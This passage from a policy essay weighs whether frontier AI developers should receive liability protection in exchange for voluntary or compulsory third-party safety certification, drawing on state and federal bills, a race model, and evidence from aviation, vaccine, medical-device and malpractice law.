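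International standards also take time to develop. The chamber praised standards bodies for bringing together thousands of experts "over many years," but frontier models change within weeks. A shared standard is a good foundation for the parts of an audit that change slowly, such as how an auditor handles conflicts of interest. It is less likely to cover how a developer should respond to a newly discovered jailbreak.

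The business groups' strongest objection is that there may not be enough competent auditors. The chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter about California's companion bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Business Software Alliance added that SB 813 doesn't require certifiers to have any minimum experience, recognized accreditation or independently validated methods. State approval could make a weak auditor look credible to customers and juries. Hadfield would reply that an auditing industry is unlikely to develop until somebody creates demand for it. Even if that is true, the first auditors may not be competent, which is a reason to be cautious about attaching legal protection to their certificates.

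### When an audit becomes expected

After California removed the shield, the Business Software Alliance objected to the clause that makes some audits relevant to lawsuits. It said the clause was unclear about which standards count, and worried that companies would feel they had to buy audits to defend themselves, making the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

It asked legislators to state that declining an audit could not, by itself, establish negligence. The enacted law says only that it doesn't create liability solely because a company failed to meet a standard. The hospital's lawyer might therefore ask the developer's chief executive why the company turned down an audit that its competitors accepted. The refusal would not prove carelessness, but a jury might find it persuasive.

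Consumer Attorneys of California believes a good audit should help the developer in court, a bad one should help the victim, and the jury should decide what a missing one means. This arrangement also gives developers a modest reason to seek certification even without protection from lawsuits. That reason would grow stronger as more competitors became certified, because courts look to industry custom when they decide what reasonable care requires.

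### Private bodies with public power

Unlike some other free-market groups, the Reason Foundation did not oppose the exchange. Its paper *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautiously welcomed the version with an affirmative defense as an alternative to heavier regulation. The foundation mainly feared that voluntary certifiers would gradually gain the power to coerce companies. It cited FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, which grew out of voluntary associations and now has a central role in regulating financial markets. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA expelling a brokerage without adequate government oversight.

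The three groups that gave the drone example also worried about private power, but for the sake of the public rather than the companies. They objected that SB 813 would hand the state's authority over an important industry to private organizations without clear instructions. The attorney general would apparently have had to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough. A certifier could also have kept its designation after misleading the attorney general, if the lie was not "material", or after breaking its own plan, if the failures were not systematic. The groups preferred that legislators make regulation mandatory for AI companies.

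The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties organization, and the Abundance Institute, a free-market one, were also on the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' list of opponents in January 2026. Neither was on the Judiciary Committee's list the previous April or the Assembly committee's list in July. The January analysis doesn't give their reasons, and they may have objected to the certifiers, so their opposition can't be counted as support for keeping liability intact.

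## The case for compulsory rules

The three groups behind the drone example, led by the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, wanted legislators simply to require that AI companies submit to regulation. Better drafting of SB 813 would not have met that demand. A voluntary scheme, however strict, lets the developers that most need oversight decline it, and competition may push them to. The argument goes like this:

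1. Safeguards that matter cost a developer time or capability.
2. A rival outside the scheme avoids that cost.
3. The liability shield is worth less than the lead a developer gives up by joining.
4. So the least careful developers stay out, and the careful ones leave or press for weaker standards.

Supporters of the exchange largely accept the first premise, and Ball's story about Ganthropic depends on it. Many safeguards place little burden on the developer, and some, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, help it directly. The argument concerns the burdensome ones, such as a month of extra testing or a filter that also blocks legitimate requests.

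The second premise follows from making the scheme opt-in, although a developer outside it can still lose in court.

Ball nearly concedes the third premise when the legal protection is weak, since he expects some developers to decline a presumption of care. He thinks a full safe harbor would attract them, but whether he is right depends mostly on how much delay would hurt them.

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote that AI companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. Fathom had already accepted part of this position in June, for catastrophic risks.

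Some developers seem to feel the pressure too. AI-related stocks fell that September after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slowing the technology's development, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). An executive who wants everyone to slow down, but won't do it alone, is behaving as the argument predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because a company gives up very little by calling for a slowdown.

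### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

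A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it minds losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is 0.2 ahead, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth about 0.4 to the follower and losing only 0.3, so it would cut its safety. At 0.4 the leader is secure, because the follower would have to drop to 0.2 to beat it, and that is worth no more than losing. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, which is its lead divided by the enmity, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

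More enmity makes this worse. If each team thought losing was as bad as a disaster, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.2. Adding teams also tends to make it worse, because the gap between first and second place usually shrinks.

A certification scheme that demands a safety level of 0.7 has very different effects in this example depending on whether it is voluntary:

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader |
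|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | Leader | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Only the leader joins | Follower | Just under 0.5 | About 50% | About 0.25 |
| Both must reach 0.7 | Leader | Just under 0.9 | About 10% | About 0.9 |

If only the leader joins the voluntary scheme, the follower wins by being slightly less careful. The world is a little safer than with no scheme, but the leader is much worse off, so it won't join unless the liability shield makes up its loss, which is 15% of the value of winning safely. The follower has even less reason to join, since it wins by staying out. Under a compulsory rule, the follower can't set its safety level below 0.7, so the leader can spend its whole lead on extra safety and still finish first.

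The model makes several assumptions that favor compulsory rules. It assumes a single race with one winner, whereas real developers release many AI systems and share a market, so a company that falls two weeks behind may catch up. It also assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by the same amount, and it leaves out customers who prefer safe products and courts that punish careless developers. The model shows how competition could defeat a voluntary scheme, but it can't show how likely that is.

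It also assumes that a compulsory rule binds everyone. If the follower is abroad and outside the law's reach, a domestic mandate leads to the outcome in the table's second row. Ball's worry about competition with China therefore applies to mandates as much as to lawsuits. An American law could bar a foreign developer from selling uncertified models to American customers, but it couldn't stop the developer from building them.

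In the paper's model, teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that sees it is only slightly behind knows that a small cut in safety will let it catch up. Laws that rely on disclosure could therefore make the race more dangerous if public audit reports revealed how far ahead a developer was. Reports that described only the developer's safeguards would not have this effect in the model.

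### When joining pays

A developer that cares only about money will join a voluntary scheme if

**expected damages avoided + gains in sales and insurance > audit cost + cost of delay.**

Delay can easily be the largest of these costs. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). If a new model raised the revenue of a developer that size by 10%, and half of the increase went on computing and other costs, each week of delay would cost the developer $65 million in profit. If certification delayed two major releases a year by two weeks each, the annual cost would be $260 million. With another $10 million for audits, joining would cost $270 million a year.

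The developer can weigh that against the money it saves in lawsuits like the hospital's. In the earlier made-up example, each such lawsuit had an expected cost of $4 million without a shield. The table shows roughly how many of these lawsuits the developer would have to expect each year for the savings to cover the cost of joining, if certification brought no gains in sales or insurance.

| Shield | Saving per lawsuit | Lawsuits needed with the delay | Lawsuits needed without it |
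|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's safe harbor | $3.5 million | 77 | 3 |
| Ohio's shield, if every state adopted it | $3.2 million | 84 | 3 |
| California's May 2025 presumption | $0.2 million | 1,350 | 50 |

Seventy-seven lawsuits a year is more plausible than it sounds. In the October week that Bernard and Hendrix examined, five of the new complaints against OpenAI came from plaintiffs other than state attorneys general. But that week may have been unusual, most private plaintiffs so far have been users or their families, and few have lost close to $40 million.

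Protection from lawsuits attracts fewer developers when the threat of lawsuits is weaker. If courts became half as likely to find that developers owe a duty to the victims of misuse, Ball's safe harbor would save a developer $1.75 million per lawsuit, and the developer would need to expect about 154 lawsuits to justify joining. If a legislature imposed strict liability, so that the hospital had to prove only causation, the safe harbor would save about $19 million per lawsuit, and the developer would need to expect only 14. A voluntary scheme would therefore work best under the harsh liability rules that many of its supporters oppose.

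#### Who stays out

The fourth premise, that the least careful developers stay out, is less certain than it looks, because a careless developer loses more lawsuits and so gains more from protection against them. Suppose two developers each expect 40 lawsuits a year, and full immunity would save the careful one $80 million and the careless one $240 million. The careful developer joins because it already does most of what the certifier asks, so joining delays it by only one week a year and costs $75 million, including the audits. The careless developer would need eight weeks to reach the same standard, at a cost of $530 million, so it stays out, as the argument predicts.

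Now suppose the certifier relaxes its standard until the careless developer needs only three weeks to meet it. Joining then costs that developer $205 million, so it joins and gets immunity for a modest improvement. A voluntary scheme can therefore fail either because strict standards keep the careless developer out, though still exposed to lawsuits, or because lenient standards let everyone join and victims lose their claims. The second failure is probably worse for the hospital.

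#### Customers and insurers

Supporters of the exchange reply that a certificate might increase sales enough to cover its cost. The developer has revenue of about $68 billion a year, and if it keeps half of any extra revenue, it could cover the $270 million cost by selling about 0.8% more. A few large banks or government departments that refused to buy uncertified models could easily make that much difference. But then the developer would seek certification even without protection from lawsuits, so legislators would not need to offer it.

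Delays can also drive customers away. If the developer permanently lost 1% of its customers to a rival because of each year's delays, its annual revenue would fall by $680 million, more than enough to cancel the gain.

Customers will also pay mainly for safeguards that protect them. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its data, but has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a criminal attack a hospital. Insurers care about harm to strangers, but a strong liability shield would remove much of their interest, for the reason Weil and Arnold give.

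### What Congress is considering

The main House proposals of 2026 would require the largest developers to accept outside verification, and none of the proposals with known liability terms offers them protection from lawsuits in return.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a certifier licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), certifiers would audit developers twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. They would check whether a developer followed its published safety framework and whether the framework was good enough.

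The draft would still let the hospital sue the developer, because it preserves common-law remedies such as negligence suits. It would give immunity to the certifier instead, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029, which partly addresses Ball's worry about underfunded regulators, though Congress would still have to provide the money.

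Developers would have gained relief from state regulation. For three years, the draft would block state laws that specifically regulate AI development. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called this part of the draft a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). So Congress, too, was considering an exchange, in which developers would accept oversight in return for relief from state rules rather than from victims' lawsuits.

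#### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and groups them by their revenue and AI development spending over the preceding three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would need an independent audit every year to check that it followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed certifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

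If the certifier finds that a very large developer's model could help criminals shut down power grids, it must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. Even without such a finding, it must report at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the certifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. If the certifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days. Defying such an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

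The bill is surprisingly lenient unless a catastrophe is imminent. A developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it refuses the certifier access or fails to respond to the certifier's report. But it can apparently respond that it will ignore the certifier's advice without being fined, unless later regulations require it to act.

Tort law could fill some of that gap. The developer must publish a redacted copy of each assessment, and the bill preserves generally applicable laws, which should include negligence law. If the published assessment showed that the certifier had recommended a better safeguard against hacking and the developer had declined to adopt it, the hospital would have excellent evidence of carelessness. Under Ohio's bill, the same assessment could help the developer defeat the hospital's claim.

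The bill's certifiers would concentrate on catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The hospital's $40 million loss falls far below that threshold, although a safeguard that stops an attack on a power grid may well stop an attack on a hospital.

People injured in a catastrophe would struggle to sue the certifier. They could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. The certifier causes no harm directly, and few auditors might accept the work without this protection. But the protection leaves the government as almost the only check on a careless certifier.

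#### The December bills and the Senate talks

The July bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, and two stronger proposals have joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared all three in early December:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still relies on private certifiers and has no binding federal safety standards.
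- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private certifiers, but developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The SAFE draft is the furthest from Ball's proposal, since it replaces the certifier with the government and adds liability. It might not help the hospital, however, because its liability rule fits a model that attacks without being asked, and a model that writes attack code for a criminal is arguably doing what its user intended.

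In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would create a *duty of care* for developers of the most capable models. According to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the senators disagreed about who should run the tests and had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

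The effect on lawsuits would depend heavily on the wording. If injured people could rely on the federal duty, they would no longer have to persuade a judge that developers owe a duty to victims of misuse. But the proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. If those laws included state negligence law, and only the government could enforce the federal duty, developers would get something close to immunity without hiring a certifier.

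### Laws the states have passed

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The law holds developers to their own published commitments but doesn't require an outside body to check that they comply. It gives developers no protection from tort lawsuits.

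SB 53 also sets no minimum standard. ARI points out that a developer could publish a framework saying that it does essentially nothing about these risks, or drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. Every large developer has to make promises but decides how demanding they are, so a company under pressure from competitors can weaken its promises instead of breaking them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed went further. It required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. This resembles negligence law, except that the state could act before anyone was hurt. The bill did not require outside verification or shield developers from lawsuits. New York has since enacted a second statute on developers' transparency and safety duties, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence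 Legislative Tracker* (2026).

In 2026, Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which is separate from the state's shield bill, SB 3444. The July FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 315, California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act as examples of laws it would override. SB 315 may therefore require some outside auditing that California's law does not.

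### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it said it would prefer federal rules. OpenAI was warier of state regulation. In August 2025 it asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had made safety agreements with the federal government or signed the European Union's code of practice. Hashim and colleagues reported that by December 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were calling for standards to keep people "in control of the future."

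The race model suggests a selfish reason for a leading developer to want compulsory rules. In the example above, the leader's payoff more than doubles when the follower has to meet the same standard. Still, it is much easier for a developer to call for standards in general than to commit to a particular bill, which might delay its next release.

Both companies have also agreed to outside audits without a liability shield. On 3 December 2026, company leaders and the heads of the Trump administration's AI task force set deadlines under a safety accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

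The accord weakens the case for the exchange, since developers evidently don't need protection from lawsuits to accept an audit in principle. It also weakens the simplest version of the race argument for compulsory rules, since six competitors agreed to act together without a law. They may have agreed largely because the White House asked all of them at once, so none had to go first. They could still hire undemanding auditors, or stop cooperating once an audit threatened a release.

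### Starting voluntarily

Supporters of a voluntary scheme argue that legislators can pass one sooner and make it binding later, but the record so far gives little support to the claim that it would pass sooner. California, New York and Illinois have enacted compulsory rules for developers, while California dropped its liability shield and Ohio's bill was still in committee in July. The comparison is imperfect, because California's law, SB 53, requires much less of developers than certification would.

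Congress has been slow as well. By late September the Senate talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Even if the SAFE draft passed, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later. A voluntary scheme could be useful in the meantime.

A voluntary certification scheme would be harder to make compulsory later if it protected developers from tort lawsuits, because certified developers would probably lobby to keep that protection. Legislators could more easily make the final version of California's SB 813 compulsory, since it offers no such protection.

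Hadfield makes a good practical objection that governments can't make companies hire certifiers that mostly don't exist. The July FRONTIER Act addresses this by giving very large developers a year to hire a certifier, starting only when the government licenses one with room for a client. Investors would have a better reason to fund certifiers than under a voluntary scheme, because the first customers would be certain to come. But if nobody qualified for a license, the requirement would never take effect.

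### Fixing the wrong standard

A more serious objection is that compulsory rules would lock in standards before anybody knows the right ones. Developers can leave a voluntary certifier that requires a useless test, but the same test in a federal statute could last for years. ARI accepts that SB 53 would be a poor federal law partly for this reason, and wants an agency that can update the rules.

Legislators can compel developers to hire a certifier without telling the certifier which tests to use. Hadfield and Clark's original plan took this approach, as does the July FRONTIER Act, under which each certifier proposes its own methods. The objection therefore applies more strongly to detailed technical mandates than to compulsory participation.

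Flexible standards could, however, let dangerous models pass. Under the July bill, certifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a certifier thinks a model will bring $200 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is only $50 billion, so the model passes, even though most people would want a much safer one. A developer could also defend almost any model by predicting large enough benefits, such as medical breakthroughs.

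The bill is also too rigid because it lets officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half as much computation, it could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to pass another bill to cover it.

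## Does protection earned by compliance weaken care? Evidence from other fields

No frontier developer has yet received protection from tort lawsuits in return for certification, so nobody can observe whether it makes developers less careful. But American legislators and judges have limited lawsuits over data breaches, anti-terrorism products, medical devices and vaccines, usually for companies that met some official standard. Economists have also measured what happened when states made lawsuits less costly for doctors, and when Congress protected manufacturers from lawsuits over old planes.

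### Ohio's defense for hacked companies

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is the closest state precedent. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company has an affirmative defense against tort claims that its poor security let someone steal the plaintiffs' personal information. To qualify, the company must have and comply with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework, such as NIST's or ISO's.

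Suppose the criminal in the earlier example had also copied the hospital's patient records. The patients might sue the hospital, which could use this defense if it had followed the federal security rules for health records.

Nobody approves a company's program in advance. The company decides for itself whether it conforms, then has to prove it in court after a breach. That may be difficult because frameworks such as NIST's have no standard certification process, as Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* pointed out. The program must also suit the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. A jury would weigh similar factors in a negligence case, so the defense probably excuses less carelessness than its name suggests. Ohio's AI bill, HB 628, is much more generous to defendants because it would make the injured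 person prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

Victims of a data breach keep their contract claims. They can also avoid the defense by suing outside Ohio under another state's law, according to Mondaq's *Ohio Law Offers Safe Harbor to Companies Meeting Cyber Standards* (2019). Regulators can still act against the company, a point Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) makes about such laws in general. People whose data a company holds are often its customers, so a contract claim may be worth something to them, but the hospital has no contract with the AI developer.

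In October 2025, some lottery players argued in the Court of Claims of Ohio that if the state offers a defense to companies with good security, it must also impose a duty to have good security. The judge in *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025) rejected this argument because the act states that it creates no private right to sue. The case concerned a state agency and did not test the defense itself, but it suggests that the hospital could not use a shield law for AI developers as proof that the developers owe it a duty of care.

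Other states have changed Ohio's model in ways that matter for AI. According to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025), a company in Utah loses the defense if it knew of a threat and did nothing. That would be a good rule to apply to an AI developer whose engineers discover a jailbreak three months after an audit. Connecticut protects companies only from punitive damages. Tennessee has gone furthest. It blocks class actions over breaches unless the company was grossly negligent or worse, and it doesn't require companies to follow any framework.

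There is little evidence on whether Ohio's companies became more or less secure. Quinn Emanuel cites a count of data breaches that rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, but it covers the whole country. Comparing Ohio companies with similar ones in Indiana would be more informative, though even that might show little, because an Ohio company with customers elsewhere could still be sued in other states.

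### The SAFETY Act

The U.S. *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002*, known as the SAFETY Act, protects companies that sell products such as bomb detectors. A company applies voluntarily, as a developer would under the AI bills, but the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether it qualifies.

The act has two main levels of protection. The first, *designation*, limits what the company can owe for a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the secretary requires it to carry. The secretary can't require more insurance than the market offers at a reasonable price. If the company had to carry $100 million and an attack did $2 billion of damage, the victims would share at most $100 million from the company, or five cents per dollar lost.

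The second level, *certification*, gives stronger protection. The secretary reviews the product's design to decide whether it works and is safe to use. If it passes, the court presumes that the company has the *government contractor defense*, which ordinarily protects firms that build what the government ordered. Victims can overcome this presumption only by showing that the company committed fraud or willful misconduct when giving the secretary information. A company that applied honestly would apparently keep its protection even if it later discovered a defect and ignored it. Ohio's AI bill is stricter on this point because it requires developers to keep telling their certifiers about new risks.

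The secretary must also consider whether the company would probably withhold the product without legal protection. None of the AI bills has such a test, and frontier developers might fail it, since they already release their models without that protection. Supporters of the exchange want to offer protection to get better oversight, whereas Congress offered it to get products onto the market.

The act provides very little evidence about care. No court had tested its protections by December 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015). The act applies only when the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism, and such attacks are rare. The department typically grants designation for five years, which would be far too long for an AI model.

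### Medical devices after *Riegel*

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve the riskiest medical devices before anyone can sell them. Congress has barred states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones, and the Supreme Court held that a tort verdict against the manufacturer of an approved device counts as such a requirement. Patients can still sue a careless doctor, or a manufacturer that broke a federal rule, for instance by departing from the approved design. But Congress created no fund to pay patients whose claims against the manufacturer are barred.

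Many other devices reach the market through a quicker review, which mainly checks whether a new device resembles an older one. Patients injured by these devices can generally still bring ordinary tort claims. The Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours reviewing a full application and about 20 on a quick one. The law therefore gives manufacturers the most protection where the public regulator has reviewed the device most thoroughly. Under Ohio's AI bill, a developer would get the same presumption whether its certifier had spent 20 hours or 1,200 examining the risk of cyberattacks, provided the attorney general had accepted the certifier's plan.

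Device makers also remain under supervision after approval. They must report serious injuries and get permission for changes that affect safety. Defective devices still reach patients. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, because they could fracture. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected claims by patients with the leads.

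It is hard to tell whether *Riegel* made manufacturers less careful. Doctors and companies report only some injuries, and the number of patients with implants keeps changing, so a rise in reports after 2008 would be weak evidence that care declined. Researchers would need to compare fully approved devices with those that got the quick review, but the two groups differ in many other ways.

### Childhood vaccines

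Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several manufacturers to leave the market in the 1980s. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which required injured people to go through a federal compensation program before they could sue a manufacturer.

A tax on vaccines funds the program, which Congress later set at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time after the vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants have to prove causation. The act covers medical costs and lost earnings, and caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000.

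A claimant can reject the program's decision and go to court, but only on limited grounds. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court barred all claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Claimants can still sue over contaminated batches and, in some cases, inadequate warnings.

Vaccines did not obviously become more dangerous after their makers gained some protection from lawsuits. During the 1990s, American doctors switched to a new whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects. In 1999, a manufacturer withdrew its rotavirus vaccine about a year after launch because federal monitoring had linked it to bowel obstructions in infants.

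Vaccine makers' protection from lawsuits is the best precedent for protection that doesn't reduce safety, but it is weak evidence that the protection itself did no harm, because manufacturers had other reasons to be careful. They could not sell a vaccine without a federal license. Public officials monitored injuries, decided which vaccines to recommend and bought many of the doses, so a manufacturer that ignored side effects could lose most of its customers at once, even if no parent could sue. An AI developer with a lax certifier would face much less pressure to be careful.

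### Old planes and careful pilots

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 is a cleaner natural experiment. It ended most product liability claims against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Before the Act, people could sue over planes built decades earlier.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied aircraft accidents from 1982 to 2003. They drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from records on more than 210,000. Half of the sample had been in an accident, so they weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. They compared planes on either side of the 18-year limit, before and after the act, controlling for each plane's model and age.

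When the maker's liability ended, a plane's chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11%, from roughly 0.74% to 0.66%. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok gave the published version's estimate as 13.6%. When he and Helland pretended that Congress had passed the act in 1987, the effect disappeared, which suggests that they were not simply measuring what happens to planes at 18. Comparing only planes aged 17 and 19 gave a drop of about 15%, though it was not statistically significant.

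The explanation seems to be that pilots took more care, or flew less, once they and their families could no longer sue the manufacturer. Owners retired old planes sooner, and the share of flying done at night, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds. The evidence on pilots' habits is weaker than the evidence on accidents, because the survey of flying hours covered only two years after the act, and the figures on seat belts and flight plans come from planes that had crashed.

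This result does not show that shielding AI developers would also reduce accidents. The manufacturers had finished designing and building these planes 18 years earlier, so their care could hardly change. Helland and Tabarrok chose this case for that reason, to isolate what pilots did. But an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can improve its safeguards every day, and it might not do so if it were shielded from lawsuits.

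The study does show that potential victims respond when they lose the right to sue. The hospital might keep better backups if it knew it could recover nothing from the developer. This benefit would probably be small, because the hospital's low chance of winning a lawsuit and its concern for its patients already give it reason to keep good backups. A pedestrian can do even less to protect themselves from a faulty self-driving car.

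Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found another way liability can make people less safe. Manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which they blame for a 90% fall in sales of new small planes. Pilots kept flying old ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also pushed some buyers toward home-built kit planes, which crash more often.

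The United States also went through a deep recession in the early 1980s, so it is hard to attribute the full 90% to plane makers' liability. The ageing effect is unlikely to matter much for AI, because users replace their models within months. The kit planes are a better comparison, because if lawsuits made the most careful American developers raise prices or withhold models, some customers would switch to less careful ones, including foreign developers that American courts can't easily reach.

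### What doctors did when lawsuits cost less

Medicine offers the most evidence on whether defendants themselves become careless when their liability is limited. Many states have capped *noneconomic damages*, the money juries award for pain and suffering, so researchers can compare how patients fared in those states and elsewhere.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals had more preventable injuries after states adopted caps on malpractice damages. According to law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review in Jotwell, an earlier version of the study compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. Avoidable injuries rose by 10–15% in the five states, but deaths did not noticeably rise. The increase in injuries was gradual, which may explain why studies that looked only at the first years after a cap had missed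 it.

The result surprised Engstrom because malpractice law gives doctors a weak incentive to take care. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, insurance pays most of the damages, and a doctor's premiums usually don't rise after a claim. The study relied on hospital billing records, which miss some injuries, and Zabinski and Black acknowledged that some other change in the five states might have caused the rise.

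*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) found that caps on damages had small and statistically insignificant effects on deaths, avoidable hospital stays, cancer screening and injuries during childbirth. The data were national hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. For hospital deaths from selected conditions, the estimates were precise enough to make an increase of more than about 2% unlikely.

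They also studied a different kind of reform, in which some states stopped judging doctors by local custom and began holding them to national standards. Doctors provided substantially better care where the new standard was higher than the old one, and their care did not get worse where it was lower.

Frakes and Jena explain the contrast by noting that malpractice law usually defers to what doctors already do. The threat of a lawsuit then gives a doctor little reason to do better than other doctors. Custom matters in AI cases too. If every developer skips a useful test, lawsuits may not lead them to adopt it, but a demanding certifier could.

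This is good evidence that the content of a standard matters more than the size of the damages. It supports the exchange less than it appears to, because doctors who fell short of the new standards could still be sued, so the higher standard added to liability rather than replacing it. A certified developer would feel some of the same pressure, since it could lose its shield by breaking its certifier's rules. There is also less reason to expect developers to stay careful if the standard drops, because doctors know their patients and have a professional duty to them, whereas the developer has never heard of the hospital and may be racing a rival.

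Currie and MacLeod's 2008 study of births, as summarized in Healthcare Economist's *Tort Reform and Birth Outcomes* (2008), found more complications after damage caps in some versions of the analysis, but fewer after states limited *joint and several liability*. Under that rule, a patient can collect the full award from any defendant who was partly at fault, usually whichever has the most money. Limiting that rule can leave a careless doctor paying more of the award. So reforms that make each party pay for its own mistakes may improve care, even if they reduce what some defendants owe, but a shield for careless developers would not make them pay for theirs.

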